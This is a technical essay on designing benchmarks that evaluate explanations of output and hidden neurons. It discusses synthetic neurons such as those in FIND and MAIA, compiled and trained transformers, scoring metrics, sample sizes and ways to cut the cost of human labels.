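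The bird labels are also less like visual features than their names suggest. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, to reduce noise in the annotations. The label "black wings" therefore applies to a fixed set of species, and a neuron can match it by recognising those species without responding to wings. Such a neuron would resemble the superclass units that Oikarinen and colleagues added to an output layer.

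### FIND: functions that imitate units

An experimenter who writes a unit's function doesn't need to train anything on labels. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions written for testing explanation methods. A method can run a function on any input but can't look at how the function works.

About 1,000 of the functions take numbers and another 1,000 take text strings. They include formulas with added noise, formulas that break down on some interval, and small neural networks trained to imitate a formula. The functions test whether a method can work out a rule by experiment, but they have little in common with a neuron that responds to a concept.

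The other 275 functions take words as input and run on the language model Vicuna-13B. 140 respond to a single concept, such as road transport, and 60 respond to either of two concepts, such as winter sports or plants. The remaining 75 look up facts, such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception such as "unless the country is in Asia". These 75 return words, so they aren't units in the sense used here.

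To make a single-concept unit, Schwettmann and colleagues instruct Vicuna to reply 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if it is not. The unit's activation is

p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two replies. The road transport unit has an activation of 0.98 for "car" and for "bus", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and almost zero for "boat".

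These units don't always respond as intended. The researchers collected ten related words for each concept from people and checked the units' activations on them. Activations averaged 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for words belonging to other concepts, but the politics unit averaged only 0.51 on its own words. The name of a constructed unit, like a class name, doesn't guarantee how the unit behaves.

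The table gives scores for three ways of describing the word functions. In the first, a language model agent chooses its own test words. In the second, the model gets ten fixed examples, two related to the function and eight unrelated, and can't run any tests. In the third, it gets the examples and can then run tests. An evaluator model reads each description and picks which of three candidates fits it, so random guessing would score 0.33.

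| Functions | Model | Agent alone | Examples alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Concepts | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Facts | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Facts | GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On the concept functions, GPT-4 mainly struggled to find words that activated the unit. The agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a unit for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Giving GPT-4 two good examples raised its score from 0.56 to 0.89. Researchers who study real hidden units usually avoid this problem by running the network on a large dataset and collecting the inputs that activate the unit most. The agent's low score is therefore a poor guide to methods that start from such inputs, and today's models would probably search better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

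The scoring is also lenient towards incomplete descriptions. Suppose a unit responds to winter sports or plants and the description mentions only winter sports. If half the test words come from each concept, the evaluator should get the winter sports words right and guess on the plants, for a score of about 0.67. That is twice the 0.33 threshold for success that Schwettmann and colleagues use in their examples. Descriptions that are too broad can also pass, because the wrong candidates come from randomly chosen functions. For example, "transport" would usually be enough to pick out a road transport word.

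Schwettmann and colleagues call FIND a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities. A method that can't describe a unit built around one concept probably can't describe neuron 136, the layer4 neuron that responds to both skiing and dogs. But success on FIND is weak evidence that a method could describe neuron 136, because no network uses the activations of FIND's concept units.

### Synthetic neurons for images

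Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built similar units for images in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, the paper that introduced MAIA, an agent that experiments on neurons before describing them. They made 85 synthetic neurons from two existing vision models. Grounded DINO finds objects that match a text and gives each match a confidence score, and SAM outlines the objects. The synthetic neuron returns the score as its activation and the outlined region as its activation map, which gives MILAN the location information that it lacks on output units.

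The neurons are of three kinds:

- About half respond to a single concept, such as stripes, paws or pizza.
- Either-or neurons respond if at least one of two concepts is present, such as "dog or car" or "stairs or fruit". If both are present, the activation is the average of the two scores.
- Conditional neurons respond to one concept only in the presence of another, such as a dog when there is also a leash.

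Under the averaging rule, if the detector is more confident about the dog than the car, a picture with both activates the "dog or car" neuron less than the dog alone would. A real neuron that adds up evidence for dogs and for cars would activate more when both are present.

The concepts come from MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset of human descriptions that proved too noisy to serve as ground truth for real neurons. Here the description defines the neuron, so it doesn't matter whether "stripes" accurately described the neuron the annotator saw.

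Rott Shaham and colleagues asked human judges which of two descriptions better matched the true one. The judges preferred MAIA's to MILAN's in 73% of trials. Interpretability researchers also used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the neurons. The judges preferred the researchers' descriptions to MILAN's in 83% of trials, and MAIA's to the researchers' in 53%.

The paper's margins of error for these figures, 0.001 or less, seem much too small. Ten judges made each comparison, so the 53% comes from about 210 judgements of 21 neurons. The usual 95% margin for that many judgements is about 7 percentage points, and it would be wider if judges tend to agree about a given neuron. MAIA and the researchers are therefore indistinguishable on this test, though both are clearly better than MILAN. The test is also purely relative, since a judge must choose one description even if both are wrong.

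MAIA also ranks above MILAN on ordinary hidden units in the automated evaluation by Oikarinen and colleagues, so the order of these two methods is the same on synthetic and real neurons. Yet MAIA matched human experts on the synthetic neurons and came last of five methods in the crowd study of layer4. These results don't conflict, because the two studies compared MAIA with different alternatives, but the synthetic-neuron result could easily make readers too optimistic about MAIA's performance on real neurons.

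Some of the difference may come from how the synthetic neurons respond. A confidence threshold discards their weak matches, leaving few weak activations to explain, whereas a real neuron may respond weakly to thousands of images for several reasons. MAIA relies mainly on strong activations, which suits the synthetic neurons.

The detector also limits which functions the researchers can build. They checked that Grounded DINO and SAM could reliably find every concept on their list, so the list leaves out much of what hidden units do. For example, a text-guided detector can't imitate two kinds of neuron that Rott Shaham and colleagues mention: those that detect edges, and those that respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern found in both flower petals and bicycle tyres. A method would have to describe functions like these in early layers, where the evidence from output units is weakest.

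### Networks built around a known program

A synthetic neuron has no layers before or after it. To get a known function inside a working network, Lindner and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to computations transformer layers can do. Operations that combine information from several positions in the text become attention heads, and those that work on each position separately become MLP layers. Each variable in the program gets its own directions in the residual stream.

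One simple program computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. An MLP layer marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. For the text "x a x x", the results are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The direction that holds this result is a hidden unit whose exact description is "the share of x among the tokens so far". A benchmark whose correct answers are class names has no units like this, because this unit represents a quantity rather than a category.

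The weights of Tracr networks are very unlike those of a trained network. A compiler sets them, most are zero, and variables don't share directions, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues also compressed some of these networks with a learned projection that forces variables to share space. Without that step, a method could do well on Tracr networks only because their weights are sparse and their variables are separate.

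*InterpBench*, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), trains transformers to have the known structure of a program. Gradient descent produces their weights, which therefore look more like those of an ordinary model. The experimenter assigns each step of the program to a part of the transformer. Training then copies one part's activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and penalises the transformer if its answer differs from the program's when the matching step's value is swapped in the same way. Swapping the activations of parts without an assigned step must leave the answer unchanged.

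InterpBench is probably the closest thing to an answer key for a realistic network, but it assigns the program's steps to whole attention heads and MLP layers. If an MLP layer marks each x, the key doesn't specify what any single neuron in that layer does. Researchers therefore use InterpBench to test methods that look for the parts of a network involved in a task, and it can't directly score a text description of a neuron. Its training is also less natural than its weights, because it trains each part to do a computation chosen in advance, which ordinary training never does.

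The synthetic model in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* comes closer to single units because its feature directions are fixed. But testing explanation methods on it would also require a correct description of what each direction responds to.

### The closest label in a dataset

The remaining approach uses ordinary hidden units, whose functions are not known for certain. Oikarinen and colleagues did this with layer4 units, giving each unit the best-matching label from a list, as measured by IoU in one study and by correlation in another.

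A hypothetical hidden unit is active whenever an image shows a dog or a car. The probing dataset has 1,000 images: 60 of dogs, 40 of cars, 90 of other animals and 810 of other things. The list of labels contains "dog", "car" and "animal" but no combinations. "Dog" has both the highest IoU and the highest correlation on the list, so it becomes the "correct" label. The last column of the table compares each explanation with that label instead of with the unit.

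| Explanation | IoU with the unit | Correlation with the unit | IoU with the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1 |
| car | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0 |
| animal | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| dog or car | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

A benchmark that scores explanation methods against this label would rank "dog" above "dog or car", although only the second describes the unit completely. An exact-match test would mark "dog or car" as wrong, just like "teapot". The benchmark would also score "animal" above "car", even though "car" fits the unit better. Methods that return a single common noun would have an advantage, as they do on output units, so the benchmark would keep one of the main weaknesses of the output test despite using hidden units.

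The correct label also depends on the mix of images in the dataset. If the dataset had 40 images of dogs and 60 of cars, the correct label for the same unit would become "car", and a method that still gave the old label would be wrong.

The error is harder to notice if the unit responds more strongly to one of the concepts. Suppose its activation is 1 for dogs and 0.5 for cars, and only the top 6% of activations, which are exactly the 60 dogs, count as active. The IoU is now 1 for "dog" and only 0.60 for "dog or car". Correlation, which uses the activations without a threshold, is still higher for the complete description, but only by 0.95 to 0.92. The best label can therefore score highly without covering everything the unit responds to. The labels that Oikarinen and colleagues chose by IoU have this weakness, since they reflect only the top 0.5% of activations.

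Some evidence suggests that real units have this problem. INVERT can combine labels with logical operations such as "or". Oikarinen and colleagues found that combinations raised its simulated correlation on layer4 of ResNet-50 from 0.187 to 0.234, so they capture something that a single label misses. Linear Explanations also improved a lot there when it could use several concepts. On the vision transformer, however, combinations lowered INVERT's score from 0.134 to 0.110. This can happen because INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, and a combination with a better AUC can have a worse correlation.

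The harm from an incomplete label depends on what the experiment tests. There is none if the aim is only to estimate a known correlation from fewer images. The first version of the "dog or car" unit has a correlation of 0.76 with "dog" whether or not "dog" is the right description, and a sampling method should recover that number.

The sanity checks for metrics are nearly as safe. The missing labels test would remove the label "dog" from about half the dog images, making a partial description worse. The extra labels test would add it to about 60 random images, only two or three of them showing cars, and IoU would fall from 0.60 to about 0.40. But if the added images happened to be the 40 cars, the description would become perfect and every sound metric should rise. The extra labels test works only if broadening a description makes it worse, which is true of a complete label but not always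 of a partial one.

The same unit causes more trouble in a test of whether a metric ranks the correct explanation first. If the answer is "dog" and the candidates include "dog or car", IoU and correlation would be penalised for ranking the better description higher. Precision would be penalised less because it would give both descriptions a score of 1, failing to distinguish them. Leaving "dog or car" off the list removes the unfair penalty, but then the test can't show whether a metric would rank the complete description highest.

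Oikarinen and colleagues limited this problem in their trial with human raters by choosing five layer4 units with clear concepts, such as lizards. That was a sensible way to estimate the raters' error rate, which they put at about 13%. But these hidden units are unusually easy to name, and raters may make more mistakes when the concept is vaguer. MAIA's synthetic neurons, by contrast, include one for "dog or car" with the full description as its answer key, so a method that answered only "dog" would score lower than one that named both.

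## How to design a benchmark that covers both kinds of unit

CoSy came closest to a fair comparison of output and hidden units, but it used only 50 units from each of five layers of one ResNet-18. A larger benchmark could likewise run the same explanation methods on several groups of units, score them with the same metric and compare the rankings. Most of the work is in making the groups comparable, so that differences in labels, settings or inputs aren't mistaken for differences between units.

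### Choosing the units

Researchers can divide a network's units by layer and type, then randomly sample the same number from each group. For a ResNet-50, the groups could be the output units, layer4, layer2 and layer1. A transformer needs separate groups for neurons, residual stream coordinates and sparse autoencoder features, because CLIP-Dissect scored about five times as high on neurons as on coordinates in the same block.

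Some benchmarks filter out units before testing. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which tests explanations of sparse autoencoder features in vision models, leaves out features that are active on almost no images, on very many images, or mainly on backgrounds. It then samples 1,000 of the remaining features that suit its test. Leaving out dead units makes sense because no explanation can fit them. But many hidden neurons are active on most inputs, and a benchmark without them would make hidden units look more like output units. Researchers should at least report how many units they removed from each group.

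A random sample of a hidden layer may also consist mostly of units that hardly affect the model's answer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore takes two samples from each autoencoder, one of 100 random active features and one of the 100 features that do the most damage when set to zero. Researchers could sample neurons the same way and report the two samples separately, since someone auditing a model would care most about the units with large effects.

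The benchmark needs a definition of activation frequency that works for every group of units, and neither a cutoff at zero nor a fixed top percentage does. One possible rule is to call a unit active when its activation is more than halfway from its median to the average of its ten highest activations. Rescaling the unit's activations or adding a constant to them would not change when it counts as active.

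ImageNet's output units should each be active on about 0.1% of images, so few hidden units will match them in frequency. Superclass units, which combine several output units, are active more often. For example, 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a unit for all dogs should be active on about 12% of the validation images. Researchers can compare it with hidden units that are active about as often. If a method still does much worse on the hidden units, frequency is probably not the reason. Researchers should also report results for the full random samples, because the matched hidden units may be unusual.

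The benchmark also needs units that respond to general concepts, specific concepts and multiple concepts. Superclass units cover the general concepts. For multiple concepts, a researcher could take two unrelated output units, such as "sea lion" and "teapot", and use the larger of their two probabilities as the activation of a new unit. The correct explanation is then "sea lion or teapot", and the activations still come from a trained network. Oikarinen and colleagues also mention a unit that is active only on flying birds, for which "bird" is too general. The conditional neurons built for MAIA cover such cases. Researchers can use these constructed units to test whether a method can produce the right kind of description, and ordinary hidden units to test how well its descriptions fit in practice.

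### One score for every group

Correlation is a good score to use for both output and hidden units, because it passed the sanity checks on every kind of unit tested. Accuracy on class names can't be the common score, because hidden units have no class names. For output units, researchers should calculate correlation from the activations before the softmax, because hidden units' activations don't go through one.

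The concept vectors should also come from the same source for every group of units. If researchers used ImageNet's labels for output units and human raters for hidden ones, the output units' explanations could score higher just because their labels contain fewer errors.

Two reference scores help with interpreting the results. The first is the correlation score of the true class name, which applies to output units. It shows roughly what a good short explanation can achieve, and it can be as low as 0.20. The second applies to all groups and is the score after shuffling the explanations among the units, which should be close to zero.

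*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that some evaluations can give high scores when the scorer ignores the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website about sparse autoencoder features, stores tests in which a language model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The marks almost always include the middle token in texts that activate the feature, and almost never do in the other texts. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features, while the language models that read the explanations had 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, so the exact figure is less certain than the problem itself. On texts cut at random positions, where this cue is absent, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and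 0.013 when given shuffled ones.

Explanation methods also have settings, which a benchmark could tune on some units from every group before reporting results on the rest, as Oikarinen and colleagues did for metrics. It would need more than their 5% for tuning, since 5% of 300 units is only 15. It makes sense to pick the settings with the best average score over the groups, because most people will run a method with the same settings on every layer.

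Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend scoring explanations on different inputs from those used to generate them. In the crowd study in *Beyond Top Activations*, most methods generated their explanations from the same ImageNet validation images that the raters later saw. This overlap probably mattered little for methods that pick one concept using all 50,000 images, but it could matter more for methods that describe a few top images, because those images also strongly influence the correlation.

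*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate sets of articles for writing and testing explanations, each with about 500,000 tokens. A language model writes each explanation from up to ten of the feature's top examples and five from each quarter of its nonzero activations. The test uses up to 50 examples from across those quarters and 50 random texts on which the feature is inactive. A harder version uses texts on which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. These texts should catch explanations that are slightly too broad, which random texts often miss.

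### Reporting each group separately

Averaging over all units can hide the result that this kind of benchmark is meant to find. All the scores in the table below are invented.

| Method | 1,000 output units | 100 hidden units | Average over all units | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.873 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.836 | 0.550 |

Method A wins if every unit counts equally, but method B wins if final-layer neurons and hidden units get equal weight as groups. With more than 500 hidden units, B would also win when every unit counts equally, even though neither method had changed. Weighting the groups equally is also arbitrary, so the benchmark should report a separate score for each group. Someone who wants to explain hidden units can then see that B does this better than A, but that both do it poorly.

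A measure of rank agreement can show whether the groups put the methods in the same order. Kendall's tau considers every pair of methods and checks whether both groups prefer the same one:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs)

With n methods, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Tau is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for unrelated orders. In the crowd study, with the SigLIP prior, the orders for the hidden layers of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer agreed on seven of the ten pairs of methods and disagreed on three, so tau is 0.4. Two random orders of five methods would agree at least this well 24% of the time.

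Tau depends on which methods are compared. Adding a sixth method that came last on both networks, such as one that returns random words, would raise tau from 0.4 to 0.6 without changing the order of the other five. Researchers should therefore publish the scores used to compute tau.

A low tau can also come from measurement noise. To check, researchers can split the layer4 units into two random halves, rank the methods on each half and calculate tau between the two rankings. If the rankings agree only moderately, there is little reason to expect output units to predict the layer4 ranking much better.

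Evaluations of sparse autoencoders show how large this noise can be. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly with different random draws of activating texts. For three of their four metrics, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. They recommend repeating an evaluation over several draws and calculating

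ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where ICC stands for intraclass correlation coefficient. They consider scores unreliable if it is below 0.5. For predicted activations, it was about zero in both models they tested, so a feature's score depended almost entirely on the draw.

Average scores were much more stable than the scores of single units in most of the conditions tested. This is encouraging for a benchmark that ranks explanation methods by their average scores, but single-unit scores need more cautious interpretation.

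Rankings are also less reliable when the candidates are similar. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 for variants of the same design. The same may be true of explanation methods, so a low tau between output and hidden units means more if the methods clearly differ within each group.

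### How many units each group needs

The crowd study used 100 units per layer, which was enough to separate the best method from the worst but not to order the ones in between. On ResNet-50 with the SigLIP prior, CLIP-Dissect's average correlation was 0.1356 with a standard error of 0.008, and INVERT's was 0.1472 with a standard error of 0.005. The difference is 0.0116. If we treat the two averages as independent, its standard error is

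√(0.008² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.0094

so the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of units, so reaching two would take about 100 × (2 / 1.23)², or 265 neurons. Even then, if the true difference is 0.0116, a study would have only a 50% chance of finding a difference of at least two standard errors. For an 80% chance, it would need roughly 530 neurons.

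By contrast, Linear Explanations led MAIA by about seven standard errors. A much smaller study would have put those two in the right order.

All five methods described the same neurons, so researchers can subtract one method's score from the other's on each neuron and average the differences. This removes variation that affects both methods, such as some neurons being easier to describe. If s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors and k is the correlation between the methods' scores across neurons, the standard error of the average difference is

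√(s₁² + s₂² − 2k·s₁·s₂)

With k = 0.5, the number of neurons needed to reach two standard errors falls from 265 to about 146, and with k = 0.8 it falls to about 74. The researchers used a two-sample t-test, which ignores the pairing. If k is positive, as seems likely, some of their comparisons are more conclusive than they appear from the published p-values. Future studies should publish every unit's scores so that others can calculate k.

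### Making labels for hidden units affordable

In the crowd study, one rater's judgement of one image cost $0.004. At that price, having three raters label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost $600 per explanation, or $600,000 for the study's 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs.

A small random sample of images would be cheaper but usually useless for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no example of it. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses importance sampling, which shows raters the informative images more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

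Write aᵢ for the unit's activation on image i and cᵢ for the concept label, both after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The correlation is then the average of aᵢcᵢ over all N images. The best images to label are those where this product is large in absolute value, but cᵢ is unknown before the study. The researchers therefore use SigLIP's estimate ĉᵢ and draw image i with probability

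qᵢ = 0.8 × |aᵢĉᵢ| / Σⱼ|aⱼĉⱼ| + 0.2 / N

The second term gives every image some chance of selection, including those SigLIP is wrong about. After collecting labels for m images, the researchers estimate the correlation as

(1/m) Σ aᵢcᵢ / (N·qᵢ)

where the sum runs over the sampled images. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts a tenth as much. No image can count more than five times as much as in a random sample, because qᵢ is never below 0.2/N. The concept's mean and standard deviation come from the same sample, with the same correction.

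This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. Because of the correction, SigLIP's mistakes mainly make the estimate less precise and don't systematically favour methods that use SigLIP.

Raters also make mistakes. The 2026 version of the crowd study, which tested ten units, put the error rate at about 23%, above the 13% that Oikarinen and colleagues estimated in 2025. At a 23% error rate, a majority vote among three raters would still be wrong 13% of the time.

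Bayesian pooling improves on a majority vote by taking into account how common the concept is. Let η be the error rate, and suppose y of m raters say that the concept is present. If the prior probability is β, Bayes' rule gives

P(present) = βL₁ / (βL₁ + (1 − β)L₀)

with L₁ = (1 − η)^y · η^(m − y) and L₀ = η^y · (1 − η)^(m − y). These are the probabilities of the raters' answers if the concept is present and if it is absent.

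With a rater error rate of η = 0.23 and a prior of β = 0.05, three "yes" answers out of three give a 66% probability that the concept is present. Two out of three give only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present, because two mistaken raters are more likely than a real example when the concept is rare. If SigLIP's estimate of 50% for the image replaces the 5% prior, two out of three give 77%. Because SigLIP's estimate can change the result this much, the uniform prior is safer for comparing methods that use SigLIP with methods that don't.

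Pooling reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques cut the study's cost from about $90,000, for random sampling with majority votes, to $2,160, or $2.16 per neuron-explanation pair.

These savings may be smaller for ordinary hidden units. Raters agreed less in the main study than in the trial on units with known labels. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.395 in the trial, but 0.274 on ResNet-50 and 0.191 on the transformer in the main study. The raters may therefore have made more mistakes in the main study than the 23% in the trial, though some explanations, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", were also hard to judge. A benchmark could measure the error rate in each group by mixing in images with known answers.

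Importance sampling also works less well when SigLIP can't recognise the concept. The researchers tested this on all 2,048 layer4 units of ResNet-50, using ImageNet labels as the concepts. The table shows the average relative error in the estimated correlation after labelling 180 images.

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Units | Error, random sampling | Error, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
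| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27.1% | 26.8% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 40.8% | 35.1% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 44.7% | 29.9% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51.3% | 21.0% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 67.7% | 8.9% |

Importance sampling cuts the error by a factor of more than seven when SigLIP recognises a concept almost perfectly, but barely reduces it when SigLIP does little better than chance. About half of the layer4 units have concepts that SigLIP recognises almost perfectly. Early layers might have far fewer such units, since the right description may be a texture or a pattern without a name. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, cutting it from 26.8% to 8.9% would take about nine times as many images and raise the cost per explanation from $2.16 to about $20.

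Comparing five methods on 265 units from each of four groups would then cost about $11,000 if SigLIP worked well in every group. If two of the groups were early layers that needed nine times as many images, it would cost about $57,000. Replacing human raters with SigLIP would be cheaper, and in the trial the error was only about 15% higher than with raters. But that trial used ImageNet concepts, and SigLIP would be least reliable on the concepts that make the human study expensive.

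Another option is to ignore SigLIP and sample images in proportion to the square of the unit's standardised activation. On layer4, this was less effective than sampling with SigLIP but still much better than random sampling. It may be better for early layers.

### Changing the probing dataset

An explanation can fit a unit well on one dataset and badly on another. Chen reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations depend on the data used to find a unit's top activations. For example, if neuron 136 were tested only on photographs without snow, a method might label it a dog unit. A benchmark can test for this by using one dataset to write explanations and another to score them, such as ImageNet and Places365.

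van der Ben and colleagues tried four text collections and found that the choice affected which sparse autoencoder features seemed most interpretable. Some of this is legitimate, because a feature for programming code will look different on Wikipedia. But the rankings also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text. When they scored features by how well a language model predicted their activations, the ten best on one collection overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict. The collection also determined which features they could test at all. In the smaller model, 258 features were active on at least one text in the Pile, compared with 215 in Wikipedia.

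A correct explanation can have a lower correlation on a new dataset because the concept may be rarer there. Researchers can compare this drop with the drop for the output units' true class names, since those names are equally correct on both datasets. The ranking of the methods is more informative than their absolute scores, especially if a method falls behind the others only on hidden units.

### Checking explanations on another task

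A benchmark can also test whether explanations help with a task that doesn't use correlation. *Beyond Top Activations* provides a good example to follow. Its classification experiment used explanations of layer4 units to find detectors for new classes, and researchers can also run it on output units. But the experiment tests only one unit per class, so each method's CIFAR-10 result depends on at most ten units.

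Reporting the AUC of a randomly chosen unit and of the best unit in the layer would make the test easier to interpret. A method that scores 0.75 has done well if the best unit scores 0.77, but not if the best unit scores 0.95. For early layers, the classes should include colours and textures, since a layer2 unit may detect stripes well and still be useless for telling cats from trucks.

Pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute offer a more direct check. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) generated such pairs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* to check which sparse autoencoder features match human-labelled concepts. The same images could test explanations of neurons. If an explanation mentions a red wing, changing only the wing's colour should lower the unit's activation. If the unit responds to the species instead, its activation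 might hardly change, even though "red wing" correlated highly with its activations on ordinary photographs.

*From Activation to Intervention* uses a different kind of pair. It gives a language model the explanation of a feature and asks which of two images activates the feature more. The test is large, with five pairs for each of 1,000 features, and it needs no human raters. It can't replace correlation, though, because the model can still pick the right image from a pair when the explanation is too broad or too narrow.

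### What recent benchmarks cover

These benchmarks contain most of the parts needed to compare output and hidden units, but each covers only some of the units.

| Benchmark | Units |
|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Output units, bottleneck neurons and linear probes, with layer4 units only in the sanity checks |
| *Beyond Top Activations* | 100 neurons from a late hidden layer of each of two image classifiers |
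| van der Ben and colleagues | About 250 sparse autoencoder features per experiment, from one layer of each of two language models |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | 100 random and 100 high-impact features per autoencoder |
| *From Activation to Intervention* | 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and image encoder |

Adding output units to the language model benchmarks would take fairly little extra compute, because the model has already computed their activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* notes that it could not check scores based on written explanations against a known answer, because its synthetic model has no text. Output units would help fill this gap, because they respond to real text and the next token provides a label for each position. The right explanation of the "York" unit would be "text where 'York' is likely to come next",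 and researchers could check whether it scores higher than "text about York".
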